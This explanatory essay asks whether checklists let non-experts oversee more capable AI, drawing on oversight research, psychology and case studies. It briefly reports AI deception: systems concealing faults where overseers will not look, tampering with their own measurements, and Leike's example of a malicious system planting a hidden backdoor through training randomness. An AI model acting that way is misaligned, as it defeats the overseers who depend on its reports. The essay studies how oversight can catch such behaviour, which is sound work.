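# Whether procedural checklists let less-capable humans oversee more capable AI systems

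## What a checklist is and what it must do for an overseer

A procedural checklist is a written set of steps or questions that a person works through to act or to judge. Airline pilots have relied on checklists since a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in the 1930s, and surgical teams use them too. Some courts now offer similar lists to people who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for work they have no training in. An AI system's overseer is the person who must accept, reject, grade or stop its work. Overseers are often less capable in the subject than the system, and it is unclear how far a good procedure can make up for the knowledge they lack.

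Rules for high-risk AI commonly require that a person keep control and make the final decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable. Developers and policymakers tell users to "review" and "double-check" what an AI system produces, but give them almost no way to do so.

An Arizona probate dispute shows what this can look like. Jeffrey Kotchka, who is not a lawyer, represented himself in an appeal against a court's decision to put his sister in charge of their late mother's estate. He relied on AI tools to write his opening brief. In July 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the decision. Furuya (2026), writing for the court in *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka*, found that six of the brief's eight citations were deficient and that two of the cases did not exist. Kotchka admitted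 that he had done nothing to verify the citations. The court struck the bad ones and ordered him to pay the part of his sister's legal fees that they had caused.

By filing the brief, Kotchka approved a piece of expert work. Some of its faults could be found without legal knowledge. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, although, as Furuya acknowledged, a layperson may have to visit a public law library to do it. Other faults were harder to find, because the brief cited real cases for principles they did not support, and a reader has to understand the judgment to notice that. Expertise alone would not have protected him either, since courts have sanctioned trained lawyers who filed invented cases without checking whether they existed.

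Courts have begun to publish lists for people in Kotchka's position. California Courts' *Using AI for Your Court Case?* has a list of ticked boxes, including "Ask AI to give sources, and check them yourself." The Arizona Court of Appeals' undated leaflet *Things to Know About Using Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* advises readers to compare every citation with official court websites, primary legal sources or a research database. A careful layperson could have found the two invented cases with either list. It is much less certain that the same person could have found the misused cases, because that requires reading a judgment as a lawyer would.

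### Four kinds of checklist

People use the word "checklist" for tools that demand very different things of the user.

A reminder list is for people who already know the job. They do the work from memory, then pause to confirm that they have left nothing out. Boston University's *Medical Advice from Atul Gawande* outlines a surgical checklist with 19 items. It takes about two minutes and does not explain how to operate. Before anaesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and the site of the incision. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role.

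With a read-and-do list, the user reads a line, carries it out and goes on to the next. Boeing has a seven-line read-and-do list for a warning light that means the forward cargo door is not secure. The crew sets the cabin pressure control to 8,000, descends to 8,000 feet or the lowest safe altitude, whichever is higher, and then releases the remaining pressure by hand. The list has no lines for notifying air traffic control or choosing an airport to land at, because professional pilots almost never forget these steps. So even a list that looks complete can depend on the reader's training.

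In a decision chart, the user's next step depends on what has just happened. Anaesthetists have one for when it is hard to get a breathing tube into a patient's airway, and the team leader uses it to choose among several plans.

A rubric is a set of pass-or-fail criteria for grading finished work. A usable rubric based on the faults Furuya found in Kotchka's brief would check that each cited case exists, that the page reference is right, that the brief states the case's rule and facts correctly, and that the case supports the point.

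An overseer mostly judges work that a machine has already done, so the rubric is the type of checklist that fits best. But the long record of checklists in cockpits and operating theatres comes largely from professionals using reminders and read-and-do lists. Good results there do not automatically carry over to a layperson using a rubric.

### What overseers have to do, and what they lack

Overseers do at least three different jobs. Suppose a company asks an AI system to fix a bug, and the system submits a code change. A reviewer who approves outputs decides whether the change goes into the product, and a mistake lets one bad change through. A reviewer who grades outputs for training gives the change a score, which developers then use to adjust the system's behaviour. A mistake that graders make consistently is worse than a single bad approval, because the system learns from it. An auditor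 checks whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run, and whether the results support its public claims about safety. The auditor judges the AI system indirectly, often from records that the developer itself produced.

In each job the overseer may face a capability gap, the difference between what the AI system can do in a domain and what the overseer can do or judge unaided. With a milder gap, the overseer could not have done the work but can tell whether it was done well, as a diner can judge a meal without being able to cook it. With a more severe gap, the overseer can neither do the work nor judge it unaided. A single document can contain both, as Kotchka's brief did. A checklist for the milder gap only has to direct the overseer to the parts of the work that need checking, but one for the severe gap must also supply some of the judgement.

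Overseers can also be limited by time. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* is mainly about work that people would understand if they spent long enough on it, but that an AI system produces in too great a quantity for them to do so. A project has to decide how much human labour to put into reviewing each action, and that determines how subtle a fault its reviewers can find. According to the essay, a whole company's effort could probably expose a bad action by the first dangerous systems, but the few minutes a reviewer really has could easily be too little. On this view, a procedure can be useful just by reducing the labour needed to reach a sound judgement, even if it makes no one wiser. In the discussion below the essay, one participant explains that the overseer needs to know how good the answer in front of them is, which is less than knowing the best possible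 answer.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the general problem, scalable oversight, as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. This is hard to study because researchers who cannot tell whether the AI system is right also cannot tell whether the overseer is right. To get around this, Bowman and colleagues adopt sandwiching, an approach Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters choose a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who score how well they did at the end. In one example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical books.

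The strict version of sandwiching forbids the non-experts any help from experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand, so a checklist written by a specialist would break the rule. If laypeople judged well with such a checklist, the experiment would show that experts can pass on their expertise in writing, but not that the method would still work once the AI system is more capable than every expert, because by then nobody may know what to put on the list.

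How well a checklist works may also depend on why the work is faulty. Bowman and colleagues distinguish models that know things we do not from models that are "acting intentionally to mislead us". As far as anyone can tell, the AI tools that Kotchka used made only unintentional errors. Such errors occur where the system is weak, so someone who has seen enough of them can write a checklist that covers them. A system that conceals its faults would put them where the overseer is least likely to look, so a checklist with a good record of catching unintentional errors may do badly at catching concealed ones.

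### The chance of catching a fault

Three quantities determine how well a checklist works. Coverage is the share of real faults that at least one item on the list addresses. Item accuracy is how often the overseer answers an item correctly when a fault it addresses is present. Follow-through is how often the overseer really carries out the item, as opposed to merely ticking it. A simple model multiplies them:

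chance of catching a fault = coverage × item accuracy × follow-through

Because the terms multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a near-zero value for another. Kotchka's follow-through was zero, so even a perfect list would have caught nothing. An overseer who sticks to the list can catch only the faults it covers, so if it covers 80% of them, a flawless one will still miss one in five.

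The model assumes that the three quantities are independent, but in practice they often will not be. For example, a hurried overseer might complete nine items on a ten-item list but always skip the slowest, such as reading the cited cases in full. Averaged over the items, follow-through is 0.9, but if half of the faults the list covers fall under the skipped item, follow-through averaged over the faults is only 0.5. The model also assumes that each fault has only one chance of discovery, so it underestimates the chance of discovery when two items could expose the same fault.

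The numbers in this example are invented but not extreme. An AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are faulty. Coverage is 0.8, item accuracy 0.7 and follow-through 0.9, so the overseer catches each fault with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, and finds about 5 of the 10. With the hurried overseer's true follow-through of 0.5, it would be about 3. Overseers also reject good work by mistake, in this example 10% of the 90 good outputs. That rate is easy to reach, because if each of ten items raises a false alarm only 1% of the time, nearly 10% of good outputs will fail at least one of them.

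| | Accept everything | Use the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 10 | 0 | about 5 |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected, out of 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 90 | about 86 |

The overseer who works through the checklist makes fewer correct decisions than one who approves everything unread. The deference baseline is the accuracy an overseer gets by accepting every output from the AI system, which is 90% here. A useful procedure has to improve on that baseline in some way.

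Counting right decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. The checklist prevents about 5 missed faults but adds 9 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed fault does more than about 1.8 times (9 ÷ 5.04) as much harm as a false alarm. In Kotchka's case it clearly would have been worth using. A false alarm would have lost him one usable citation, while the faults he missed lost him the appeal and part of his sister's fees. The checklist might well not be worth using for a tool that suggests wording for office emails. The calculation also leaves out the overseer's time, which raises the threshold further.

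A checklist also becomes harder to justify as AI systems improve. If only 1 output in 100 is faulty and nothing else changes, the checklist catches about one fault for every 20 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed fault does at least about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Rejections can still help an organisation decide which outputs to send to a specialist. In the original example, about 5 of the 14 rejected outputs are faulty, compared with 1 in 10 of all outputs. An organisation that has a specialist review rejected work instead of discarding it therefore benefits considerably from a checklist that looks like a failure when judged on accuracy alone.

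Measurements suggest that the deference baseline is hard to beat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with people recruited online on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using confidence ratings to choose between the two answers raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing would have reached only roughly 78%. The people answered the questions themselves, without a checklist, and a good procedure might help them catch more errors. But the strongest current systems are well ahead of GPT-5-mini and probably leave even less room for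 people to improve on their answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) tested procedures for human judges and found no overall advantage over simply consulting an already accurate model.

There are three main positions on whether a checklist can do better than this when its user lacks the relevant expertise. Optimists argue that a good procedure can substitute for expertise, because specialists can turn much of what they know into steps that any careful person can follow. Sceptics reply that a checklist helps only people who already know the work, because others lack the knowledge to answer its items correctly. A third group would have humans decide what needs checking and AI systems carry out the checks.

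## The case that a good procedure can stand in for expertise

Optimists about procedure draw on four arguments. Each, if sound, gives a reason to think that a careful person with the right steps could judge work they could not have done. Two of the arguments come from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, one from psychology, and one from the study of organisations. Most of the people who made them were not writing about checklists.

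### Judging is easier than producing

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* opens its examples with puzzles such as sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Some alignment researchers think most intellectual work is like this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had argued that people could not verify important technical proposals from AI systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He appealed to practical experience and did not argue the point at length.

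Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the case at greater length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Some of his examples are mathematical. Suppose a formula has 50 variables, each either true or false, and we want to know whether any combination of values makes it true. There are 2^50 combinations, about a million billion, and no known method reliably avoids an enormous search as such formulas grow. But anyone can check a given combination by substituting the values. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems is likewise hard to solve but easy to check, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

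A company cannot practically spend as long evaluating an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. Leike argues that if evaluation were not much easier than the work, promotions and dismissals would be essentially random.

His most interesting numbers come from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, on how consistently committees judge the same papers. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, compared with the 62.5% expected if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total, so they provide a real signal for about one-eightieth of the effort. But committees can agree and still be wrong, and these reviewers were themselves researchers. The experiment suggests that experts can judge work faster than they can produce it, but it doesn't show whether laypeople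 can judge it at all.

Leike gives counterexamples of his own. Shoppers can compare smartphones, but they cannot tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label claims without laboratory equipment, so many poor supplements are sold. He also suspects that rewriting a program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it, if the reviewer is not allowed to run the code. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

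So the argument holds only if the capability gap is of the milder kind, in which the overseer can recognise good work, perhaps after using a checklist to see where to look. Evaluation that takes little effort is not enough by itself. In one of Leike's examples, a malicious AI system plants a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this attack will miss it. A checklist item to confirm where the random numbers came from would help, but only after somebody has discovered the attack and written the item.

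### Dividing a hard judgement into easy ones

Few people can judge a long technical argument as a whole, but many more may be able to judge a single step. Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller's non-profit research organisation, worked on this possibility under the name factored cognition, which means splitting sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks.

Ought (2020) tried a version for judging called factored evaluation, in which different people each judge one small step of a large piece of work. An expert reads a film review and makes a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backs the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert picks out quotations that count against them. The judges don't read the review. One judge sees a single subclaim and its quotations, and estimates how likely the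 subclaim is to be true. Another sees the main claim and the subclaims, and estimates how likely the main claim is if all the subclaims are true. The claim passes only if every step does.

Ought used film reviews as practice material. It eventually wanted "naive judges to spot-check complex arguments from domain experts" in fields the judges knew nothing about, but its early results fell far short of that.

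Requiring every step to pass makes sense, because an argument with one bad step does not support its conclusion. But it also means that the longer a sound argument is, the more likely judges are to reject it, because false alarms accumulate over steps as they do over checklist items. If judges accept a sound step 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will accept a sound 20-step argument only 36% of the time. Asking several judges about each step reduces the problem, provided they don't all misunderstand the step in the same way.

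Ought later applied similar reasoning to how developers build and train AI systems. *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two kinds of supervision. Supervising outcomes means measuring how good a system's results are and adjusting the system to improve them. Supervising process means checking that each step is the right thing to do. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although they had never seen it unfold in space, because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

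There are two reasons to judge a system by its process rather than its outcomes. Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful, as with a thirty-year forecast. A capable system may also learn to make its results look good when they aren't, for example by interfering with the measurement.

As an example of a process, Ought describes how someone might find out whether iron supplements would help them:

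1. Decide what exactly the question is, including what kind of iron and what benefit.
2. Search for studies.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard every study that fails any of these tests.
5. Summarise what remains, or loosen the question and search again if nothing does.

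Ought admits that this is "far from a great process", but it fairly represents what optimists have in mind. A layperson can follow much of it, because studies usually state whether they are randomised trials, and readers can compare themselves with the participants. The risk of bias is harder to judge, because noticing that a trial measured the wrong thing or lost too many participants takes some training. The procedure therefore reduces the need for expert judgement but doesn't remove it.

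Much therefore depends on how finely the work can be divided. Ought sees the fundamental problem as reducing long tasks to short ones that make sense independently. If some short tasks still need an expert, or if the fault lies in how the steps fit together, a layperson is no better off. Christiano gives some reason for hope. He expects early powerful AI systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects. An overseer might be able to inspect such work at the points where the small tasks connect. He also points out that many methods fall between copying each step of human reasoning and training only on final results.

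Commercial pressure may work against this. Ought conceded that developers could almost always do better on any single measure by training a whole system on its results, and that doing so makes the meaning of its parts less clear. Systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. The pressure to train this way has probably grown since. Wei says reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, finally works in a general sense, and he thinks this is why easily verified tasks are so important.

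### Simple rules against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, a trained person considers the facts of a case and forms an overall judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts. The formulas did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that even a crude formula would be good enough.

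The formulas are weighted sums. With three facts about a person, x₁, x₂ and x₃, the prediction is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

In what Dawes calls a proper model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes. In an improper model, the weights come from a rougher method, such as putting the facts on a common scale and counting them equally.

Dawes tested both the fitted formula and the equal-weight formula on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The formulas used each student's entrance examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college to predict how highly the faculty would later rate them. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, the fitted formula 0.38 and the equal-weight formula 0.48. Squaring these correlations shows that they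 accounted for about 4%, 14% and 23% of the variation in faculty ratings, respectively.

None of the three predicted well, and the committee's figure is imprecise. The committee's rating scale had changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the students for that comparison. A correlation of 0.19 in a sample of 23 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.6, so this example could not establish much alone. Stronger evidence comes from the accumulated research, in which Dawes found no study where clinical judgement beat statistical prediction when both used the same coded facts.

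Part of the explanation is consistency. Another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, studied 29 clinical judges who used a personality test to tell neurosis from psychosis, and he built a formula to imitate each of them. For 26 of the 29, the formula diagnosed more accurately than the person it imitated. Dawes and others argued that this is because the formula applies a judge's underlying policy without the distractions that make the judge inconsistent. A checklist might do the same for an overseer who gets tired or is impressed by a fluent answer. It might help even where nobody can measure the right answer, since weighting every item equally requires no record of past outcomes.

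The weights hardly seem to matter. Formulas with random weights also outdid human judges in the situations that Dawes reviewed in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, as long as each weight had the right sign. This is encouraging for optimists, because if the hard part is knowing which facts to look at and whether each one counts for or against, an expert can do it once and write down the answer.

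But somebody also has to supply the facts. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was. A formula based on those features predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not. The doctors were poor at combining their observations, but only someone with training could have made them. Dawes says that a linear model cannot replace the expert in deciding "what to look for". Many items on a rubric for AI work will be closer to reading a biopsy, which takes years of expertise, than to reading an examination score off a form, which takes none.

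Adding up scores also lets strengths offset weaknesses, which suits student admissions better than oversight. A legal brief that cites one invented case is unacceptable even if its other seven citations are accurate. An overseer usually needs a rule for rejecting work that has certain faults, whatever its strengths, and the research on weighted sums provides little evidence about how well people can write such rules.

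### Specialists who work for people who know less

Ministers direct scientists, and hospital managers direct surgeons. The sociologist Max Weber considered modern bureaucracy superior to other kinds of administration on purely technical grounds, much as machines are superior to production by hand. A bureaucracy arranges offices in a hierarchy, runs them by general rules that people can learn, and gives each office fixed duties that stay the same when its holder leaves.

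A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, has applied this account to AI. On that view, a well-designed bureaucracy can steer intelligent agents towards common goals better than anything else can, and it matters little which agents fill its posts. AI systems could therefore hold narrow posts with limited authority and gain influence only when someone higher up promoted them. The people at the top would not have to match the abilities of every system below them, because the bureaucracy's structure would provide much of the control.

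In the comments, one reader objected that managers pursue their own promotion or their department's figures at the expense of the organisation's purpose, and that no bureaucracy has fully prevented this. The reader offered Robert Moses as a test case, arguing that a structure meant to control advanced AI should at least have been able to control him. Moses rose through New York's bureaucracy, and got a great deal built, by mastering the rules and using them for his own ends. Another reader pointed out that bureaucracy settles how an organisation enforces its rules but not what the rules should be. A third worried that rules pile up until nobody can change anything. The contributor answered that this may reflect the limits of human communication and might not apply to AI systems.

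The contributor also conceded that it was not yet clear how the structure would help with the hardest case, superintelligent AI, beyond points others had already made. Weber himself regarded bureaucracy as an instrument that any controlling interest could use, so a good procedure can still serve bad purposes.

The claim that heads of organisations manage without expertise is also doubtful. Weber's officials are trained specialists, and much of the checking inside a bureaucracy is one specialist checking another. *Supervising unreliable experts*, a short essay on the same analogy, lists reporting lines, peer review, retrospectives and red teaming (asking colleagues to attack a plan) as ways organisations catch experts' mistakes. According to the essay, supervisors learn from these exercises which questions to ask, and those who stay too far from the subject make poor decisions. The analogy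 supports the optimists only if the control comes from the organisation's structure and not from the expertise spread through it. Real organisations rarely separate the two, so their success is weak evidence that a layperson with a procedure could oversee an AI system alone.

### A seven-step procedure

In *Known Good, Known Bad*, a chemistry-education paper, Lavinda (2026) titles one section "Human oversight must be procedural". She argues there that people who oversee AI without a defined procedure can be won over by fluent answers. She proposes testing an AI system the way a laboratory tests an instrument, with samples whose true values are already known. The table lists her seven steps and the knowledge each seems to require.

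| Step | In her chemistry example | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the answer independently | Calculate the true yield of a reaction | Someone who knows the chemistry |
| Preserve a verified reference | Keep a correct lab report unaltered | A specialist to verify it, anyone to keep it |
| Introduce one known change | Turn 2.75 millilitres into 2.75 litres | A specialist to choose it, anyone to type it |
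| Compare a neutral request with an explicit audit | Ask for an ordinary evaluation, and later for a line-by-line search for errors | Anyone who has the wording |
| Recompute quantities from the inputs | Work out the yield by hand | Anyone who has the right method |
| Locate where the answer goes wrong | Quote the faulty reasoning and recalculate | Usually a specialist |
| Record the access conditions and time | Note the product, the settings and the date | Anyone |

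Lavinda tried the method on an undergraduate experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid using hydrogen peroxide. She wrote one correct report and five with a planted error, and in July 2026 gave each to the free version of ChatGPT in a separate conversation. She first asked for a routine evaluation, then wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, and finally asked for a line-by-line audit. ChatGPT caught three of the five errors after the first request and all five after each of the others. It raised unfounded doubts about the correct report but kept the right yield.

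Lavinda ran each conversation once, which gave 18 responses about a single experiment, and she scored them herself knowing which reports contained errors. She did not test students or compare overseers who had the procedure with overseers who lacked it. Her trial therefore shows what the procedure can reveal about an AI system, but it provides no direct evidence that following the procedure makes people better overseers.

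The report with the wrong unit shows why it matters who carries out the steps. The system at first accepted the figure of 2.75 litres of cyclohexene, concluded that the peroxide would run out first, calculated a yield of 51.2% and praised the product's purity. When told of the assistant's doubts, it noticed the wrong unit but claimed that the peroxide would run out first either way, and kept the 51.2%. In fact, 2.75 millilitres contains about 0.0271 moles of cyclohexene, and there is enough peroxide to make about 0.0294 moles of adipic acid, so the cyclohexene runs out first and the yield is about 55.5%.

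A layperson with a checklist that covered only whether the system had found the planted error would have ticked the box and accepted a wrong yield. With the correct yield written on a card, the same person could have seen that 51.2% was wrong, though probably not why. Lavinda proposes reusable packets containing such a card, the two versions of the report, the fixed questions and a scoring guide for the replies. A chemist could prepare a packet once for many people to use. They would learn how the system performs on problems the chemist has already solved, but they would still have to decide how far to trust it on a problem nobody has solved.

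## The case that a checklist helps only those who already know the work

The surgeon Atul Gawande, the best-known advocate of checklists, described them in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) as quick, simple tools that "buttress the skills of expert professionals", not as a replacement for expertise. He wrote that people often mistake them for complete how-to guides.

This follows from Gawande's account of why professionals fail. He borrows a distinction between ignorance, where science does not know enough, and ineptitude, where the knowledge exists but people fail to apply it. Professionals train for longer than ever, he argues, and still fail because there is too much knowledge for anyone to apply reliably. In one of his stories, a trauma team did almost everything right for a man with a two-inch stab wound, but nobody asked about the weapon, a bayonet that had gone into his aorta. A one-line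 reminder would have been enough for that team, because its members already knew how to treat a deep wound.

An overseer less capable than the AI system fits neither category. The knowledge exists, but the overseer never learned it, so a checklist can't remind them of it.

Gawande got much of his advice on writing checklists from Dan Boorman, who wrote them for Boeing. According to *The Checklist Manifesto*, Boorman wanted lists to be short and to use the terms of the field. He thought lists that try to spell out every step stop people from thinking. A checklist for laypeople would have to explain the terms and spell out most of the steps, so it would be longer and its users would be more likely to skip parts.

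Gawande toured an unfinished tower in Boston as a layperson. On the upper floors, he saw that rainwater had pooled against the concrete core, which looked wrong even to him. The lead structural engineer explained that the core had probably settled under its own weight, and that the floors would level out once the steel frame carried its full load. Gawande had no idea what to make of this answer. The builders used a schedule that required the specialists to consult one another by set dates, and did not rely on people like him to judge the explanation.

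One case in the book favours the optimists. Johns Hopkins Hospital authorised nurses to stop doctors who skipped a step when inserting a central line, a tube into a large vein, and infections nearly disappeared. A nurse who isn't inserting the line can still see whether the doctor has draped the patient. Sceptics can accept this, because their claim is about checklist items that take training to judge.

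In the simple model of how overseers catch faults, such items lower item accuracy. Suppose an expert and a layperson use the same list, with coverage of 0.8 and follow-through of 0.9, and the expert answers 90% of items correctly while the layperson answers 50%. The expert then catches about 65% of the faults and the layperson 36%. Sceptics also worry about coverage, because the list can contain only what its author knew to look for.

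### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. We can pick out a friend's face from a crowd but cannot say how. Polanyi also used the example of cycling. A physicist can write down how sharply a rider must turn, at a given speed and angle of lean, to stay upright, but nobody learns to ride by studying the formula. Likewise, an experienced lawyer may sense that a brief misreads a case before being able to say why. That lawyer's checklist would contain only the part of this skill that the lawyer could put into words.

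The best reply is that people can often pass on tacit knowledge without putting it into words. Polanyi described how the police let witnesses build a face from pictures of noses and mouths. Lewis Goldberg's formulas did something similar for clinical judges. But the witness still has to recognise the right features. The cycling example is also limited because anyone can see whether a rider has fallen off. Tacit knowledge hinders oversight only when people need it to judge the work as well as to do it.

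Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how people acquire such knowledge. Their 1986 book *Mind over Machine* sets out five stages:

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a fixed speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues from experience, such as the sound of the engine.
3. A competent performer chooses a goal and plans how to reach it.
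4. A proficient performer sees at once what matters, but still has to work out what to do.
5. An expert usually sees what to do as well.

On this account, a layperson with a checklist is at the first stage. A learner driver who follows a rule to change up at a set speed may stall the car on a steep hill, and an added rule about hills would still not cover heavy loads. Experts got past the rules through practice, which a written list cannot supply. Experts who only approve AI work may even lose some of the skill they gained from practice.

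However, the brothers based their stages mainly on descriptions of how skilled people experience their work, not on measurements of how well they judge. The studies that Dawes reviewed measured judgment and found no advantage for expert intuition. Driving and chess give fast, clear feedback, so intuition may develop much better there than in predicting how a patient will fare. An overseer also doesn't need mastery, only enough skill to improve on the deference baseline.

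The psychologist Gary Klein criticised procedures more directly. In *Streetlights and Shadows*, he argued that in complex situations people need judgement to follow a procedure well and to notice when it no longer fits. In an earlier book, *Sources of Power* (1998), he describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, as they would on any kitchen fire, but it barely responded. The living room was also hotter and quieter than the lieutenant expected. He ordered everyone out, and soon after, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about.

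Klein accepted that procedures can substitute for skill in orderly settings. In 2009 he and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the setting is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Few overseers of a new AI system have had such practice. Klein's criticism gives overseers a reason to distrust their procedures, but most of them have no trustworthy intuitions to use instead.

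### Problems that do not divide well

Optimists hope to avoid the need for judgement by dividing a hard question into easy ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized an ambitious version of this idea, in which a person with little time to think passes parts of a question to assistants, who pass smaller parts to their own assistants, and so on without limit. Developers would train an AI system to play all of these roles.

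Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as assembly lines show. But solving alignment this way means dividing every sub-problem, and the whole effort may fail if people cannot divide even one. If there are 100 sub-problems and each independently has a 98% chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is about 13%. Wentworth thinks the true odds are poor, because companies have strong incentives to divide intellectual work cleanly and still divide it badly. Ought's experiments with relay programming had also gone badly. He said he was airing one-sided intuitions, not his considered view.

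An engineer who agreed with him explained why dividing is so hard. On the hardware teams he had worked on, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, which someone who judged only the laser would have missed. A chip problem could also show that the team had misunderstood what users needed.

Critics replied that human organisations fail partly because their members want different things, and that many copies of one AI system would not have this problem. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also worried that persuasive messages would spread up the chain of assistants whether or not they were true, even if everyone meant well. He was more receptive to the point that copies need to work out how to cooperate well only once, whereas an organisation has to teach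 every member. He said that if this is what makes the scheme work, people should test it now.

A checklist for overseers does not require that every problem can be broken into smaller parts. If only an expert can answer an item, the overseer can send it to one or reject the work. Wentworth's objection is much more serious when there is no expert to ask.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

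*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client does not know enough to see that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks the buyer's ignorance is usually the main obstacle to buying intellectual work. A seller can hide problems in work that looks right, or both sides can wrongly believe they understand each other. A buyer who cannot tell that something went wrong also cannot learn from it.

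In Wentworth's AI example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds no sign that it is trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text tends to follow such a question, and had not assessed the plan. The colleague's finding was correct, but a check for deception could not show whether the model had assessed the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

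In the comments, Jonathan Paulson objected that the argument proves too much, since companies successfully buy intellectual work all the time and nobody could design an iPhone alone. Wentworth replied that the buyer could usually have done each piece, or is buying something fairly standard. Where neither is true, he thinks buying the work mostly succeeds because experts can catch one another's mistakes.

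Simon Fischer pointed out that a client can click through an app to see whether it works. As a counterexample, Wentworth cited his uncle in the septic business, who had paid for a simple app to keep track of customers and got a mess. Fischer answered that nobody needs to program to notice that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had noticed but could not afford to keep paying developers until he found a good one. This obstacle is smaller with AI systems because another attempt costs little, but trying again only helps with faults the user can see.

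Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, thought that non-experts can buy almost anything if success is easy to verify and they can offer a credible reward. John F. Kennedy did not have to understand rockets to commission a Moon landing, because anyone could see whether the astronauts had returned. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because there was then no standard method for testing whether a treatment worked.

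Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, noted that if people cannot recognise a good solution to alignment, they will not succeed by doing the research themselves either. Wentworth answered that people can improve, and that those who want to hand the problem to AI have usually not tried hard to understand it. Vanessa Kosoy argued that if checking ideas were no easier than inventing them, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. She therefore thought that a very cautious project might get some use out of research done by AI.

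These replies work well for products whose faults show up in use. They are weaker for a claim that an AI system is safe, because a false claim may look as convincing as a true one until something goes wrong.

### Who writes the list

Good design can prevent many errors, but the designer has to know which errors people make. Wentworth recalls an aircraft with identical, adjacent levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the gear as they came in to land, and the solution was to put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Someone writing a checklist also has to know which mistakes to guard against, so giving the list to a layperson does not remove the need for an expert.

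*The Checklist Manifesto* recounts how ice in the fuel lines caused both engines of British Airways Flight 38 to fail as it approached the runway in 2008. The pilots' instinct was to increase power, which probably made the problem worse. Investigators later worked out that idling the engines would have let the ice clear, and Boeing got new instructions to pilots within about a month. Later that year a Delta crew had a similar problem, followed the new checklist and landed safely. The checklist gave them knowledge that experienced crews had lacked, but only after an accident and an investigation by people who could understand what had gone wrong.

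Once an AI system is more capable than every specialist, nobody may be able to write such a list in advance. People could still add items after each failure, as Boeing did, if they notice the failure, survive it and understand its cause.

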